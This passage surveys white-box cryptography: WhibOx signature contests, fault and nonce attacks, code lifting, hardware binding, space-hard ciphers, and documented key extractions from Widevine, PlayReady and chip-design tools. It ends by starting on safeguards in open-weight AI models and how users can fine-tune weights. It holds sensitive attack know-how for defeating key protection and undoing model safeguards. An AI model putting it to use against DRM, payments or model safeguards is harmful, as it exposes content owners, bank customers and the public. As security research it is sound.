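IDEMIA's team broke the lighter version, number 227, by logging its arithmetic. The program inverted the product of the nonce and a secret constant, though the nonce never appeared by itself. Recording this product for two signatures gave two equations in two unknowns, the constant and the private key d. The lighter version also had biased nonces, since changing one bit of the hash changed the nonce by less than 1/256 of n. The heavier version used equations of higher degree, a second nonce variable and a secret transformation of the hash, and it withstood all of IDEMIA's automatic attacks.

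Bauer and colleagues broke each version by deleting a single line of its source code, although the signature check had seemed to protect both against faults by rejecting faulty signatures. The line reduced a number modulo p, and they think it belonged to the check, which then accepted a wrong signature. IDEMIA's team found no usable fault in the lighter version.

A self-check that works properly still misses some faults. If the attacker changes the nonce before the program computes r, the result is a valid signature with a different nonce. An attacker who forces the same nonce on two messages can compute the key from the two signatures, both of which pass the check.

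Bauer and colleagues suggest making faulty signatures useless to the attacker instead of trying to detect them. In the simplest version, the program computes r twice with different code and splits d into two parts. It derives a secret number v from the message, subtracts v from one part and adds it to the other. In a correct run, v cancels out. If a fault changes only one copy of r, v remains in the equation as an extra unknown, and each new message adds another unknown. This defence fails if the attacker can change both copies in the same way. A more complex version resists more kinds of single fault, but Bauer and colleagues did not analyse attacks that use several faults or combine faults with reading memory.

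Ordinary obfuscation may have helped the attackers. Bauer and colleagues ran a short test program through Tigress, an obfuscation tool that many contestants used. Disabling individual instructions produced three different wrong outputs before obfuscation and more than 22 afterwards. Their automatic fault attack also worked in many more places in an ECDSA program after it was obfuscated.

### The 2024 contest

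WhibOx ran its fourth contest from late May to the start of September 2024, this time allowing random nonces. WhibOx's *Competition Rules* raised the limits to ten seconds per signature and 50 megabytes each of storage and memory, but blocked nearly all requests to the operating system, so a program could not simply get random numbers from it.

Even a poor source of randomness could slow an attacker down. If the nonce changes between the correct run and the faulty one, the two equations have three unknowns, and the basic fault attack fails. The attacker first has to find the source and freeze it. Freezing it would make a program that used only that source repeat its nonces, so a careful designer would compute the nonce from both the source and the message.

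According to the Wikipedia article *White-Box Cryptography*, designers submitted 47 programs and attackers broke all of them, the strongest after almost five days. WhibOx lists IDEMIA and a team from the BSI, with the independent researcher Aron Gohr, at the top of both tables:

| Team | Points for best design | Points for best break | Entries broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEMIA | 224.03 | 160.15 | 32 |
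| BSI and Gohr | 160.15 | 224.03 | 46 |
| Giesecke+Devrient | – | 48.39 | 38 |
| Nicolas Tranchant | 26.78 | 2.02 | 14 |

Breaking a program earned the attacker as many points as the program had at the time, so the matching scores mean that each of the top two teams broke the other's best program. The BSI team broke 46 programs, which is every entry but one. The rules did not let teams break their own programs, so the remaining entry must be the BSI team's.

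The looser size and time limits probably do not explain why programs lasted longer. As in 2019, a program's points were its performance score times the square of its survival time in days. Since no program lasted five days, IDEMIA's winner must have had a performance score of about 9 or more. By the contest's formula, the product of its running time, size and memory was therefore at most a twelfth of what the tighter 2021 limits allowed.

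Experience is a more likely explanation, since the two leading design teams had both spent the previous contest breaking other people's programs and had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. They do not appear to have published their 2024 designs, so it is hard to tell whether they protected the nonce better or mainly made their programs harder to read. WhibOx lists no later contest and is looking for a host for the next one.

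### Why AES programs lasted longer

The main difference between ECDSA and AES is that ECDSA needs a new secret nonce for every signature. AES needs no such secret, and a designer can leave out randomness without making the cipher itself insecure. In ECDSA, an attacker can get the key by learning the nonce, making it repeat, or predicting a few of its bits, so the designer has to protect both the function that produces the nonce and every later step that uses it.

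ECDSA's algebra is also simpler to attack than that of AES. An AES key byte passes through a non-linear S-box, so attackers usually guess the byte and test the guess. ECDSA's signing equation is linear in the private key d once the nonce is known, and attackers can recover the whole key at once from a few signatures whose nonces are related in the right way.

The usual defences are hard to apply efficiently to ECDSA because it uses large numbers. Barbu and colleagues consider it a real challenge to protect such complex operations with encoded tables while keeping the program efficient. The best AES entries used masked circuits of single-bit gates, and AES needs only about 31,000 gates before masking. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes thousands of gates. Sir Kwit's programs needed about two million operations on numbers of that size, though many were simpler than multiplication.

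The size of the computation gives the designer some protection against differential computation analysis. Barbu and colleagues estimate that recording one 64-bit register throughout a three-second run would produce 72 gigabytes, and the attack needs dozens of runs. ECDSA also has no S-boxes to serve as an obvious target. Neither group used the method in its automatic attacks; faults and bad nonces made it unnecessary.

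Designers of signature programs also had much less research to build on than AES designers, who had been learning from published attacks since 2004. Bauer and colleagues could find only a few papers on white-box public-key algorithms, one of which relied on a trusted third party and a cloud server. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) observes that researchers had not formally defined security for white-box programs of this kind.

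## Running the program without extracting its key

Hiding the key better does not prevent code lifting, in which an attacker copies the decryption routine out of an app and runs it elsewhere. The imaginary table with 2¹²⁸ entries would hide an AES key perfectly, but anyone with a copy could still use it to decrypt. Alpirez Bock and colleagues draw the same conclusion about ideal obfuscation, under which a program would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

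Bogdanov and Isobe, in *White-box Cryptography Revisited*, treat copied code as a larger key. A designer can try to make this code useless by itself, tie it to one device or application, or make it so large that copying it takes a long time.

### External encodings

With external encodings, the decryption program in a film app produces a scrambled film, and the player removes the scrambling just before it shows the picture. Someone who copies only the decryption program gets unwatchable output.

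But someone who also copies the step that removes the scrambling gets the film. The designer therefore has to keep that step somewhere safe, and Bogdanov and Isobe ask why the app would not do the whole decryption there. One possible answer is that removing a simple scrambling takes less work than running AES, but attackers have already found ways to recover simple scramblings.

A program with external encodings also no longer computes standard AES, which many systems require. Marlin, a standard for protecting digital content, specifies AES-128, and banks need their systems to work together. Bogdanov and Isobe conclude that external encodings mainly suit private DRM systems, where one company controls both the server and the player.

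### Binding the program to a device

Hardware binding keeps the standard cipher but makes the program depend on a particular device. It requires a component that can keep a secret even from an attacker who controls the rest of the machine. In the model of Alpirez Bock and colleagues, the component holds a master key. This key and a label that identifies the program determine a subkey, which the designer builds into the program together with the encryption key. The program then encrypts a message in three steps:

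1. It computes a query from the message and sends it to the hardware.
2. The hardware computes a response from the query, the label and the master key.
3. The program checks the response with its subkey and encrypts the message only if the response is correct.

Malware on the device can record a response and take it away with a copy of the program. The query therefore depends on the message, so that a recorded response works only for the message it came from. If an attacker learns the subkey, the designer can choose a new label and issue a new program without replacing the hardware.

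Alpirez Bock and colleagues define security as a game called IND-WHW (indistinguishability for white-box cryptography with hardware binding). The attacker receives the program and can ask for hardware responses and for the subkeys of other programs. The attacker then submits pairs of messages and receives the encryption of either the first message in every pair or the second, but may not ask for the hardware's responses to these messages. The design is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing at telling which messages the game encrypted. The attacker can also win by forging a valid ciphertext.

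An attacker who extracts the encryption key wins immediately. So does one who removes the hardware check from the program, because they can then encrypt one message from each pair and compare the results. An attacker can also win by forging the hardware's responses. The definition therefore covers both key extraction and code lifting, but not malware that stays on the phone and relays the program's output to a payment terminal elsewhere. Alpirez Bock and colleagues leave such relay attacks to other defences.

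Binding a program to an application is harder to define. Suppose the program works only after the user enters a password. A white-box attacker can record the password and use it with a copy of the program. If the definition assumes that the attacker can't do this, the password must be about 128 bits long to resist guessing. But then the app could store the exclusive-or of the key and the password and would need no white-box cryptography. Hardware that counts failed attempts would allow a short PIN, but a phone with such hardware might be able to protect the key without white-box software. Alpirez Bock and colleagues leave the definition as an open question.

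### A cipher that no program can protect

Alpirez Bock and colleagues also constructed an encryption scheme that is secure against a black-box attacker but has no secure white-box version without hardware. They start with any secure scheme and modify it to check, before encrypting a message, whether the message is itself a program that performs the same encryption. The modified scheme runs the message on several secret test inputs and compares the results with its own. If they all match, it includes its key in the output. Otherwise it encrypts the message as usual.

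A black-box attacker can't trigger the trap, because writing a program that behaves like the protected one would require the key. A white-box attacker already has the protected program and only needs to give it a copy of itself as the message. Better obfuscation doesn't help, because the protected program must produce the same outputs as the original, including the one that contains the key.

Nobody would use this scheme in practice, but the result shows that no method can protect every secure cipher. It may still be possible to protect AES, though a proof of that would have to use some property of AES beyond its ordinary security.

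The trap fails against a program bound to hardware. A copy of such a program doesn't work as an encryption program without the hardware's responses, so it doesn't pass the test.

In 2019 Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and three others showed how to protect a bound payment app that uses any secure authenticated encryption scheme, meaning one that also detects forged messages. Their construction encrypts each message under a fresh key. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which disguises a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour was the original.

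The proof depends on making part of the program unreachable. The program encrypts only if a secret value from the hardware, stretched into a longer string, matches a stored string. The proof replaces the stored string with a random one. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't tell the difference, but almost certainly no value stretches to the random string. The encryption part can then never run, so removing its key doesn't change the program's behaviour. After obfuscation, the attacker can't distinguish the versions with and without the key, so the real program doesn't reveal the key. This argument fails for an unbound program, which has to work on every input without outside help and so has no part that the designer could make unreachable.

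Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for a phone. Alpirez Bock and colleagues therefore also argue on practical grounds that an attacker with a lifted copy can run it only as often as their supply of hardware responses allows, which limits the traces they can collect for differential computation analysis. The researchers proposed a contest in which a server would stand in for the hardware and give each attacker a fixed number of responses. The attacker would then submit 100 pairs of messages and have to identify the encrypted message in, for example, 80 of them.

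The limit on runs is plausible for a payment app, where the attacker doesn't own the phone, but much less plausible for a film app, where the attacker is the customer and can use the hardware as often as they like.

### Ciphers with very large tables

Bogdanov and Isobe took a different approach in 2015 and designed a new family of ciphers, called SPACE, around a large table. In SPACE-16, the table has an entry for each 16-bit value x:

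T(x) = the first 112 bits of AES(00…0 ‖ x)

Here ‖ means joining two strings of bits, and AES uses a secret key. Each round looks up the first 16 bits of the block in the table, then XORs the entry with the other 112 bits and the round number. It then moves the first 16 bits to the end. After 128 rounds the block is encrypted, and running the rounds backwards with the same table decrypts it.

The program doesn't need to hide the table. An attacker who reads every entry has 65,536 known AES inputs and most of each output, but would still have to break AES as a black box to find the key. A server that has the 16-byte key can compute entries when it needs them, so only the customer has to store the table.

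The attacker can still copy the table and use it in place of the key. To measure how hard this is, Bogdanov and Isobe introduced *space hardness*. A cipher is (M, Z)-space hard if an attacker who has less than M of the table data cannot encrypt or decrypt a random block with probability above 2⁻ᶻ. If the attacker has a share f of the entries and the cipher makes R lookups per block, the chance of having every entry it needs is about f^R. SPACE-24 has a 218-megabyte table and makes 128 lookups, which gives these figures:

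| Share copied | Data copied | Chance of decrypting a random block |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55 MB | 2⁻²⁵⁶ |
| 50% | 109 MB | 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| 90% | 196 MB | 1 in 720,000 |
| 99% | 216 MB | 28% |
| 99.5% | 217 MB | 53% |

An attacker therefore needs almost the whole table. These figures describe only the simplest attack, and Bogdanov and Isobe claim more cautiously that an attacker with a quarter of the table has at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of succeeding.

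SPACE was slow, partly because a server without the table needs at least 128 AES computations per block. In *Towards Practical Whitebox Cryptography*, Bogdanov, Isobe and Tischhauser replaced it with SPNbox, which processes all parts of the block in parallel and builds its tables from smaller ciphers. SPNbox runs up to 18 times faster than SPACE when both use tables.

| Bits looked up at a time | SPACE table | SPNbox table |
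|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.84 KB | 256 bytes |
| 16 | 918 KB | 131 KB |
| 24 | 218 MB | 50 MB |
| 32 | 51.5 GB | 17 GB |

SPNbox makes fewer lookups, so its security margin is smaller. The 32-bit version makes 40 lookups per block, and by the same formula an attacker with a quarter of the table succeeds with probability 2⁻⁸⁰. The attacker would still need about 98% of the table for an even chance of success.

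Space hardness concerns only random messages. This is a limitation for authentication, where any valid forgery may be useful. An attacker who chooses the message can copy just the table entries that message needs, which take up less than two kilobytes for SPACE-16. Chakraborti's *Security in the White-box Setting* concludes that no cipher can prevent this if the attacker can choose each lookup after seeing the previous one. Shi's *RubikStone* nevertheless proposes a scheme intended to prevent it.

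A large table also doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe a scheme that computes an authentication code with a huge key but encrypts the message and the code with a small one. Nobody can produce valid messages without the huge key, but a white-box attacker can read the small key from the program and decrypt everything.

### Slowing down the theft

The table now serves as the key, and anyone who controls the device can read it. The protection comes from the time and bandwidth needed to send the table elsewhere. Koike and Isobe (2021), in *Yoroi*, suggest that sending about 20 megabytes would attract attention on a payment terminal with a slow mobile connection. A 218-megabyte table would hinder a film pirate less, since many films are larger than that. A 51.5-gigabyte table would be inconvenient to share, but the service would first have to deliver it to every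 honest customer. Alpirez Bock and colleagues think such programs suit equipment that a company delivers with its own storage, such as a cable television box.

Malware can also stay below any alarm threshold by sending data out slowly. At 16 megabytes a day, it would send out the whole SPACE-24 table in two weeks. The owner can stop this by changing the key, but must then decrypt and re-encrypt all the stored data, which takes a lot of work and briefly exposes the data in memory.

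Koike and Isobe designed the cipher Yoroi to avoid this. Its owner can replace the tables regularly without changing the cipher, so old data remains readable and the attacker has to start again. They call this *longevity*. In Yoroi-16, each lookup produces 16 bits, but the mixing step that follows uses only the last four. The other 12 pass unchanged to the next table, so the designer can scramble them at the output of one table and unscramble them at the input of the next, as with an internal encoding. Each update replaces this scrambling. Koike and Isobe claimed that Yoroi would remain secure if an attacker obtained less than 1/64 of the table entries, chosen at random, between updates.

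Todo and Isobe (2022) disproved this claim in *Hybrid Code Lifting on Space-Hard Block Ciphers*. The last four bits of each output stay the same after every update, so an attacker can take the 4,096 inputs whose outputs end in 0000 and number them from smallest to largest. Each of these inputs has a different scrambled 12-bit value, so the attacker can replace the scrambled values throughout the table with these numbers. The result is the same whichever scrambling the owner chose, which lets the attacker combine data stolen before and after an update.

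Todo and Isobe also considered an attacker who steals a little data and then uses the cipher from outside, choosing messages and seeing their encryptions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A More Practical Attack Against Yoroi*, later reduced the amount of stolen data this requires. The table compares the attacks on Yoroi-16:

| Attack | Stolen data | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Todo and Isobe, malware that renumbers the tables | 1/64 of the table data after each of 171 updates | Negligible |
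| Todo and Isobe, random entries only | 1/64 of the table data after each of 2³⁶ updates | 2⁴⁹ steps |
| Todo and Isobe, with access to the cipher | 100 bytes, once | 2³³ steps |
| Wei and colleagues, with access to the cipher | 16 bytes, once | 2³⁴ steps |

Only the attack with random entries contradicts Koike and Isobe's claim, and it is impractical because 2³⁶ updates would take over 2,000 years at one per second. The attack with 171 updates is a serious threat, since malware that can read the tables can probably also renumber them. The last two attacks fall outside the designers' claims and require the target to process about nine billion chosen blocks, but they still undermine the idea that small leaks are harmless. Wei and colleagues need no table entries, only the key of an ordinary AES step at the end of Yoroi.

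SPNbox resisted attack much better. Todo and Isobe's attacks on its three larger versions take between 2⁹⁶ and 2¹²⁴ steps for an attacker who has a quarter of the table and access to the cipher. This is less than the 2¹²⁸ they were testing for, but far more than anyone can carry out.

After the attack on Yoroi, Todo and Isobe considered longevity an open problem again. *EWEMrl* (Chakraborti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposed two new ciphers, co-designed by Isobe, who had helped to design SPACE, SPNbox and Yoroi and then to break Yoroi. The paper claims longevity only against malware that reads and sends out table data without running the program or adapting its choices to what it has already seen. A white-box attacker can do both, so the new ciphers solve a narrower problem than Yoroi was meant to solve.

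### New goals and existing standards

Protecting a program against copying may be easier than hiding an AES key. Extracting the key from a SPACE table requires a black-box attack on AES, and cryptographers have not found one in more than two decades. Alpirez Bock and colleagues likewise argue that hardware-bound security may be possible even if hiding the key without hardware is not.

The SPACE approach succeeds by giving up compatibility with AES. Bogdanov and Isobe criticise external encodings as incompatible with Marlin, which specifies AES-128, but SPACE isn't AES-128 either. It suits much the same private systems as external encodings, where one company chooses the cipher at both ends. Its clear advantage in those systems is that it doesn't need a safe place on the customer's device for the matching half of an encoding.

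Hardware binding is compatible with existing standards, because a bound AES program gives ordinary AES output on the right device. But without practical obfuscation, the designer still has to hide an AES key from someone who can read the program, and must also stop that person from removing the hardware check. Restricting the program to one device makes some attacks harder, but an attacker who succeeds once no longer needs the device.

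A single application may need both kinds of protection. A payment app could use a space-hard cipher for the credentials it stores, which would hinder malware that can't send out the whole table. It would still need the standard algorithm to compute the cryptogram that authorises a payment, and a way to protect the algorithm's key.

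## Hidden keys in video players, payment apps and chip-design files

A film service, a bank and a chip designer can hide a key in the same way but suffer very different losses when someone extracts it. The loss depends on how much the key gives access to, how quickly its owner can replace it, and whether a server still has to approve each use.

### Widevine and its three levels

Widevine is Google's DRM system. According to *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022), it runs on platforms including Chrome, Firefox, Android devices and smart TVs, and services such as Netflix and Disney+ rely on it.

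As Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues explain in *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard* (2024), the player downloads the encrypted film from one server and requests a licence from another. The licence contains the content key, which decrypts the film. Only this player should be able to read that key, so the player needs its own long-term secret, the device key. Anyone who extracts the device key can read the content keys in that player's licences and save unencrypted copies of the films.

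Widevine's levels differ in where this work happens. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, an area that the device's ordinary software cannot inspect. Slashdot's *Security Researcher Cracks Google's Widevine DRM (L3 Only)* quotes Google's definitions:

- At L1, the device does all the cryptography and all the video processing inside the trusted environment.
- At L2, it does only the cryptography there.
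- At L3, it does everything in ordinary software, often because it has no trusted environment.

L3 is therefore the level that depends on white-box cryptography.

On 2 January 2019 the British researcher David Buchanan announced that he had completely broken L3 after a few evenings' work. Android Police (2019) quotes him as saying that he recovered the key from Widevine's white-box AES program by differential fault analysis. Buchanan used existing public tools and, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Compromise Netflix Content in Widevine DRM Hack*, called the attack "scarily trivial". He published no attack code. Google acknowledged the weakness, but Buchanan thought it could do little about it. Later that year a team from the security company Fidus announced another break, also without details, and hinted that it was working on L1.

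In October 2020 another researcher published a tool that defeated a white-box program for the public-key cipher RSA elsewhere in L3. Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that it was updating Widevine with the latest code protection and that the weakness did not affect L1 or L2. Tools for bypassing L3 continued to circulate in 2021 and 2022. The security company Neodyme reports that people have often broken L3 in recent years, and that the projects its researcher knew of took the device key from a running player without attacking the cipher. At the 2025 hack.lu conference, a speaker showed that device keys were still recoverable. Each manufacturer receives its own version of the L3 code, so an attacker may have to adapt a method for each version.

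Google and the streaming services seem to expect such breaks, because they limit what an L3 device can receive. Services such as Netflix and Hulu usually check a device's level before sending a film, and L3 devices get the lowest quality (iGuRu, 2019). Someone who extracts an L3 key can copy every film the service will send to that device, but only at that quality. Honest customers with L3 devices get the same poor picture.

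The limit on L3 stream quality works only if pirates can't get a better copy elsewhere. One person with a compromised L1 device could release the film in high definition. Services also have to enforce the limit, and those tested on Windows in 2024 did so much less strictly.

### PlayReady on Windows

PlayReady, Microsoft's DRM system, also has a software level, SL2000, and a hardware-backed one, SL3000. SecurityWeek reports that in 2022 the Polish researcher Adam Gowdiak told Microsoft he could download protected films from the Canal+ service in Poland after hacking set-top boxes. His lab, Security Explorations, then spent about nine months on the Windows version of PlayReady.

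Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* reports that Gowdiak extracted content keys from PlayReady's software level on Windows 10 and 11 and used them to decrypt 1080p films from Canal+. On 1 May 2024 the lab announced in *Microsoft PlayReady white-box cryptography weakness* that it could also reconstruct content keys from the data of PlayReady's white-box program. Gowdiak's first attack worked only during a short period, but this data has to stay in memory for as long as the film plays. He thought a fix might require a complete redesign.

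Gowdiak also extracted the private keys that identify a PlayReady player to the licence server. This was more serious because anyone who has these keys can request licences and decrypt content keys without running the protected player. According to Gowdiak, neither Microsoft nor the streaming services can detect that someone has stolen them.

The lab hoped to sell its research to Microsoft, so it had a reason to present the findings as important, but it also offered an independent way to check them. Every PlayReady licence ends with a signature, and the key for that signature arrives in the same encrypted package as the content key. Gowdiak used the extracted signature keys to recompute the signatures on licences from Canal+, Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video and Sky Showtime, and the results matched the originals. The services neither confirmed nor denied that the content keys were real.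 Amazon said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the technique against Prime Video.

None of the services Gowdiak tested required hardware protection on Windows. He puts Windows 10's market share at 69% in March 2024 and explains that computers without the necessary hardware used software-level protection by default. A service that refused to send high-definition films to those computers would have given many paying customers a worse picture. Because the services accepted software-level protection, an attacker who broke it could copy films at 1080p.

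Microsoft and the services had two ways to limit the damage afterwards, and neither worked well. The first was to change the content keys. Gowdiak found that Netflix licences were valid for 10 hours, HBO Max licences for 6 hours and Canal+ film licences for a month. Licence expiry is useful against customers who stop paying, but an extracted content key still decrypts the same file after the licence expires. One Canal+ film had the same content key on 21 March and 11 May 2024, and Gowdiak saw no key changes on the other services he compared. To replace a content key, a service has to encrypt the film again, which does not affect copies people have already saved.

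The second was to revoke the stolen identity, so that licence servers would refuse it. Microsoft had said it revoked certificates if there was a lot of real-world piracy or strong pressure from content owners, according to a message from Gowdiak reproduced by Bournemouth University CERT. By March 2024, a year and a half after his first report, Microsoft had not revoked the certificate he had used against Canal+, but it did so on 12 August 2024. It took Gowdiak less than an hour to regain access with an identity from a Windows computer. The licence server for the set-top boxes accepted it because Microsoft's system used the same root of trust for both kinds of device.

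Microsoft could revoke the Windows identity too, but an attacker who can easily get another loses little. In August 2025 Security Explorations published an identity that Microsoft's activation service had issued for a made-up device. In its last test, on 14 October 2025, the lab found one of the original weaknesses unchanged in Windows 10 after Microsoft's final regular update.

Hardware-backed protection also had a leak. In August 2025 Red Hot Cyber reported that someone had leaked certificates for SL3000, the level that protects 4K films. Microsoft sent a takedown notice to GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, which indicates that the certificates were genuine. The source is unknown, so the leak does not show that anyone broke the hardware. Even if nobody did, pirates might be able to use the certificates to decrypt high-resolution films.

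### Payment keys that work once

A phone that pays at a shop terminal has to prove to the card issuer, usually a bank, that the payment is genuine. It does this with a secret session key, according to EMVCo (2025), which maintains the card companies' technical standards. With host card emulation, an ordinary Android app has to protect this key without a separate secure chip.

*White-box Cryptography with Device Binding from Token-based Obfuscation and more*, by Agrawal, Alpírez Bock and colleagues, explains why payment companies still want white-box cryptography when phones contain more and more security hardware. Every iPhone has a secure element, but only some Android phones do. Android's built-in key store works on many more, but each use takes time, malware in the operating system can intercept its results, and it does not support every cipher. It gained support for Triple DES, an old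 cipher that payment systems rely on heavily, only with Android 9. A white-box program can do the whole calculation on any phone and use the key store only to tie itself to the device.

The app also has to work offline, so it cannot fetch a key for every purchase. Instead, the issuer's server sends it a supply of *limited-use keys* in advance. The app stores these keys encrypted and decrypts one when the owner pays. The white-box program hides the key that decrypts them.

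Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues give a simplified version of such a system in *Security Reductions for White-Box Key-Storage in Mobile Payments* (2020). They call the limited-use secrets tokens:

1. The server generates random tokens, keeps a copy of each and encrypts them with a payment key that it has created for this user. It sends the phone the encrypted tokens and a white-box app that contains the payment key.
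2. When the user pays, the app takes one token and checks that it is running on the right phone, using the hardware binding described earlier.
3. The app decrypts the token and uses it to encrypt the payment details.
4. The server looks up its own copy of the token and uses it to check the request. It then deletes the token, so nobody can use it again.

The app can also refuse to encrypt some payments, such as those above a fixed amount or outside a range of dates. An attacker who extracts the payment key can avoid these restrictions by decrypting the stored tokens and preparing requests without the app or the phone. But if the phone held ten tokens, the attacker can make at most ten payments, all from one person's account. To get anyone else's tokens, they would have to attack another phone.

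The issuer sees each request before it pays, so it can reduce the loss further with checks that don't depend on keeping a secret from someone who has the app. It can set its own limits, refuse a purchase that looks unusual, or cancel all the tokens when a customer reports a stolen phone. Alpirez Bock and colleagues also mention comparing the phone's location with the terminal's, which can reveal an attacker who relays a payment to a distant shop.

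Software can also turn a merchant's phone into a card terminal. The hidden keys then help protect the card details of every customer who pays there, so one compromised phone can affect many people. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Contactless Payments on COTS (CPoC) Security and Test Requirements* (2019) tells designers to assume a white-box attacker. Testers must try to defeat the app's protection without the server's monitoring, take account of known attacks on DRM systems, and estimate what the attack would cost. According to *Understanding the PCI white-box cryptography requirement for CPoC* (2020), an article by Intertrust, which sells white-box software, the rules also require new white-box keys every month and the deletion of old ones within six months. The council has since published a broader standard, MPoC, that builds on these rules.

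The public knows much less about the security of payment apps than about video players. Agrawal and colleagues, one of whom worked at Visa, write that nobody outside the companies knows exactly how commercial products implement their white-box ciphers or how secure they are. Specialist laboratories test these products. Keysight's *Stay Ahead with the New PCI MPoC Standard Certification* advertises more than 200 security evaluations of payment apps that use host card emulation, many of them presumably by Riscure, the testing company it bought. EMVCo requires certified products to pass a new evaluation every year, and The Paypers reports that a white-box toolkit from PACE passed one.

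These tests are better evidence than a vendor's own claims, but outsiders cannot learn from a certificate how long the product resisted or what the testers found. Riscure founder Marc Witteman's team had broken almost every white-box program it tested.

Few published breaks of named payment apps would be only weak evidence that the apps are strong. A thief who can extract payment keys has good reason to keep quiet, whereas film pirates reveal their success whenever they release a film. A bank that sees a fraudulent payment may never learn how the thief made it. Thieves may also not bother attacking the white-box program, because they would first have to get malware onto the phone, and they might then find it easier to trick the owner into approving a payment or revealing a password.

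### One key for every copy of a chip-design tool

Companies that design computer chips often buy parts of the design, called IP cores, from other companies. An IP core can be anything from a simple connector to a complete processor. Sellers want customers to use their cores without reading or copying them, so a standard called IEEE 1735 lets sellers deliver a core as an encrypted file that only approved design software can open.

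The seller encrypts the file with a fresh session key, then encrypts that session key separately for each design tool the customer might use. Each tool has a private key that recovers the session key. If a file supports five tools, any of their five private keys opens it, so the file is only as safe as the least protected tool. The standard recommends using the same private key in every copy of a tool and allows the vendor to build that key into the software.

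In 2021 Julian Speith and five co-authors reported in *How Not to Protect Your IP* that they had extracted all the private keys from six leading tools:

| Tool | Protection of the keys | Keys recovered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Quartus Prime | Almost none | 1 | 1 hour |
| Cadence Xcelium | Almost none | 2 | 1 hour |
| Lattice Radiant | Almost none | 1 | 3 hours |
| Siemens ModelSim | White-box | 3 | 3 days |
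| Microsemi Libero SoC | White-box, obfuscation, anti-debugging | 1 | 1 week |
| Xilinx Vivado | White-box for four keys, obfuscation, anti-debugging | 5 | 2 weeks |

The reverse engineers were a master's student and a doctoral student, both with several years of experience. A senior cryptographer helped them analyse the white-box programs. They could decrypt almost every protected core in the industry. They could also change a core and re-encrypt it, which would let a criminal or a foreign government hide a malicious circuit in a part that the buyer could not inspect.

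Researchers extracted the RSA keys hidden in all three white-box programs, which took seconds once they understood the designs. Xilinx's design was the most elaborate. It cut the private key into five-bit pieces and disguised them with a secret relabelling of the 32 possible values. There are more than 2¹¹⁷ such relabellings, far too many to try, but the program's tables contained enough information to work out the right one. Before they knew the Siemens and Xilinx keys, the researchers could already open files with copies of the programs' decryption routines.

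Most of the two weeks on Xilinx's tool therefore went into finding and understanding the program. Speith and colleagues concluded that only strong obfuscation had delayed them significantly. They defeated most of the anti-debugging measures with public tools.

The design-tool vendors had little reason to spend more on protection, because few of them sell cores of their own. If someone extracts a key from a tool, the main victims are the companies whose cores that key can decrypt, and they cannot improve the tool themselves.

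Speith and colleagues told the vendors about the weaknesses at least three months before publication. All six acknowledged the findings and either had updated their tools or were working on updates. The IEEE, which publishes the standard, declined several offers to discuss the attacks and insisted on calling IEEE 1735 a "recommended practice". A vendor can put a new key in the next version of its tool, but every seller then has to re-encrypt its cores and stop supporting the old key. Files that customers already have still open with the old key, and they can keep those files for as long as the design has value.

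The tool opens files without contacting a server, so neither the seller nor the vendor can notice or refuse a suspicious request. The vendor could instead run the tool on its own server and send the customer only the results. Speith and colleagues consider this practical for some customers, but companies that design military hardware often have to work on computers with no network connection. The finished chip layout also contains the core in another form, which a skilled and patient customer can analyse.

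### How far one break reaches

The table compares what the owner of each key can do after an attacker has extracted it:

| Hidden key | What it exposes | How fast the owner can replace it | What a server still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widevine L3 device key | Films sent to one device, usually in low quality | A software update may stop the attack, but saved films stay readable | Whether to send a licence, and at what quality |
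| PlayReady player identity | Films that a service licenses to it, at up to 1080p in the 2024 tests | One revocation took almost two years, and a new identity got round it | Whether to accept the player or insist on hardware |
| Key in a payment app | The unused tokens on one phone | The issuer can cancel the tokens and send new ones | Whether to approve each payment |
| Private key in a chip-design tool | Every file encrypted for that tool | A new version can use a new key, but old files stay readable | Nothing, once the customer has the file |

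A shared key allows one attack to serve everybody because the attacker has to do the work only once. The team that broke the winning AES program of 2017 spent about 200 hours on it and expected another program from the same generator to take a few hours. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers and the attacker needs three hours for each new key:

- If all the customers share one key, the attack costs 200 hours in total, or 12 minutes per customer.
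- If each has a different key but the same design, it costs about 3,200 hours. The attacker also needs access to every customer's copy.
- If each has a different key and a completely different design, it costs 200,000 hours.

No company can afford to invent a new design for every customer. Giving each customer a separate key is much cheaper, but automated attacks reduce the benefit. An attack that takes three minutes per key could extract the keys of 1,000 more customers in 50 hours.

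A shared supplier can spread the damage further. Speith and colleagues found that Widevine and Xilinx used the same white-box method for RSA, so both had probably bought it from another company. They had finished analysing Xilinx's tool in August 2020, two months before somebody else published an attack on the same method in Widevine. Anyone who understood one product had a good start on the other, although the two are commercially unrelated.

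Separate keys help a bank much more than a film service, because every bank account is different but every subscriber watches the same films. A pirate who extracts one player's key can publish the decrypted film for anyone to watch. Gowdiak points out that a single dishonest subscriber paying 10 to 15 euros a month can expose a film that may have earned nearly a billion dollars. Changing the keys more often does not solve this problem. Satellite television uses a new key every ten seconds, yet pirates have still caused broadcasters serious trouble by sharing the keys. A film also remains worth watching after its owner has replaced every key, whereas a payment token is worthless once the server has deleted it.

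## Safeguards built into released model weights

The developer of an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run, cannot cut off a user after release the way a bank can cancel a stolen payment token or a film service can refuse to send a licence. Some developers and researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards against misuse into the model itself. They face much the same problem as white-box designers, because the person they want to restrain has a complete copy and can change any part of it.

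A language model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it continues a text. Training sets them by repeatedly running the model on text, measuring how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The longest stage, *pretraining*, uses an enormous collection of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it for refusal training, in which the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune them on their own examples.

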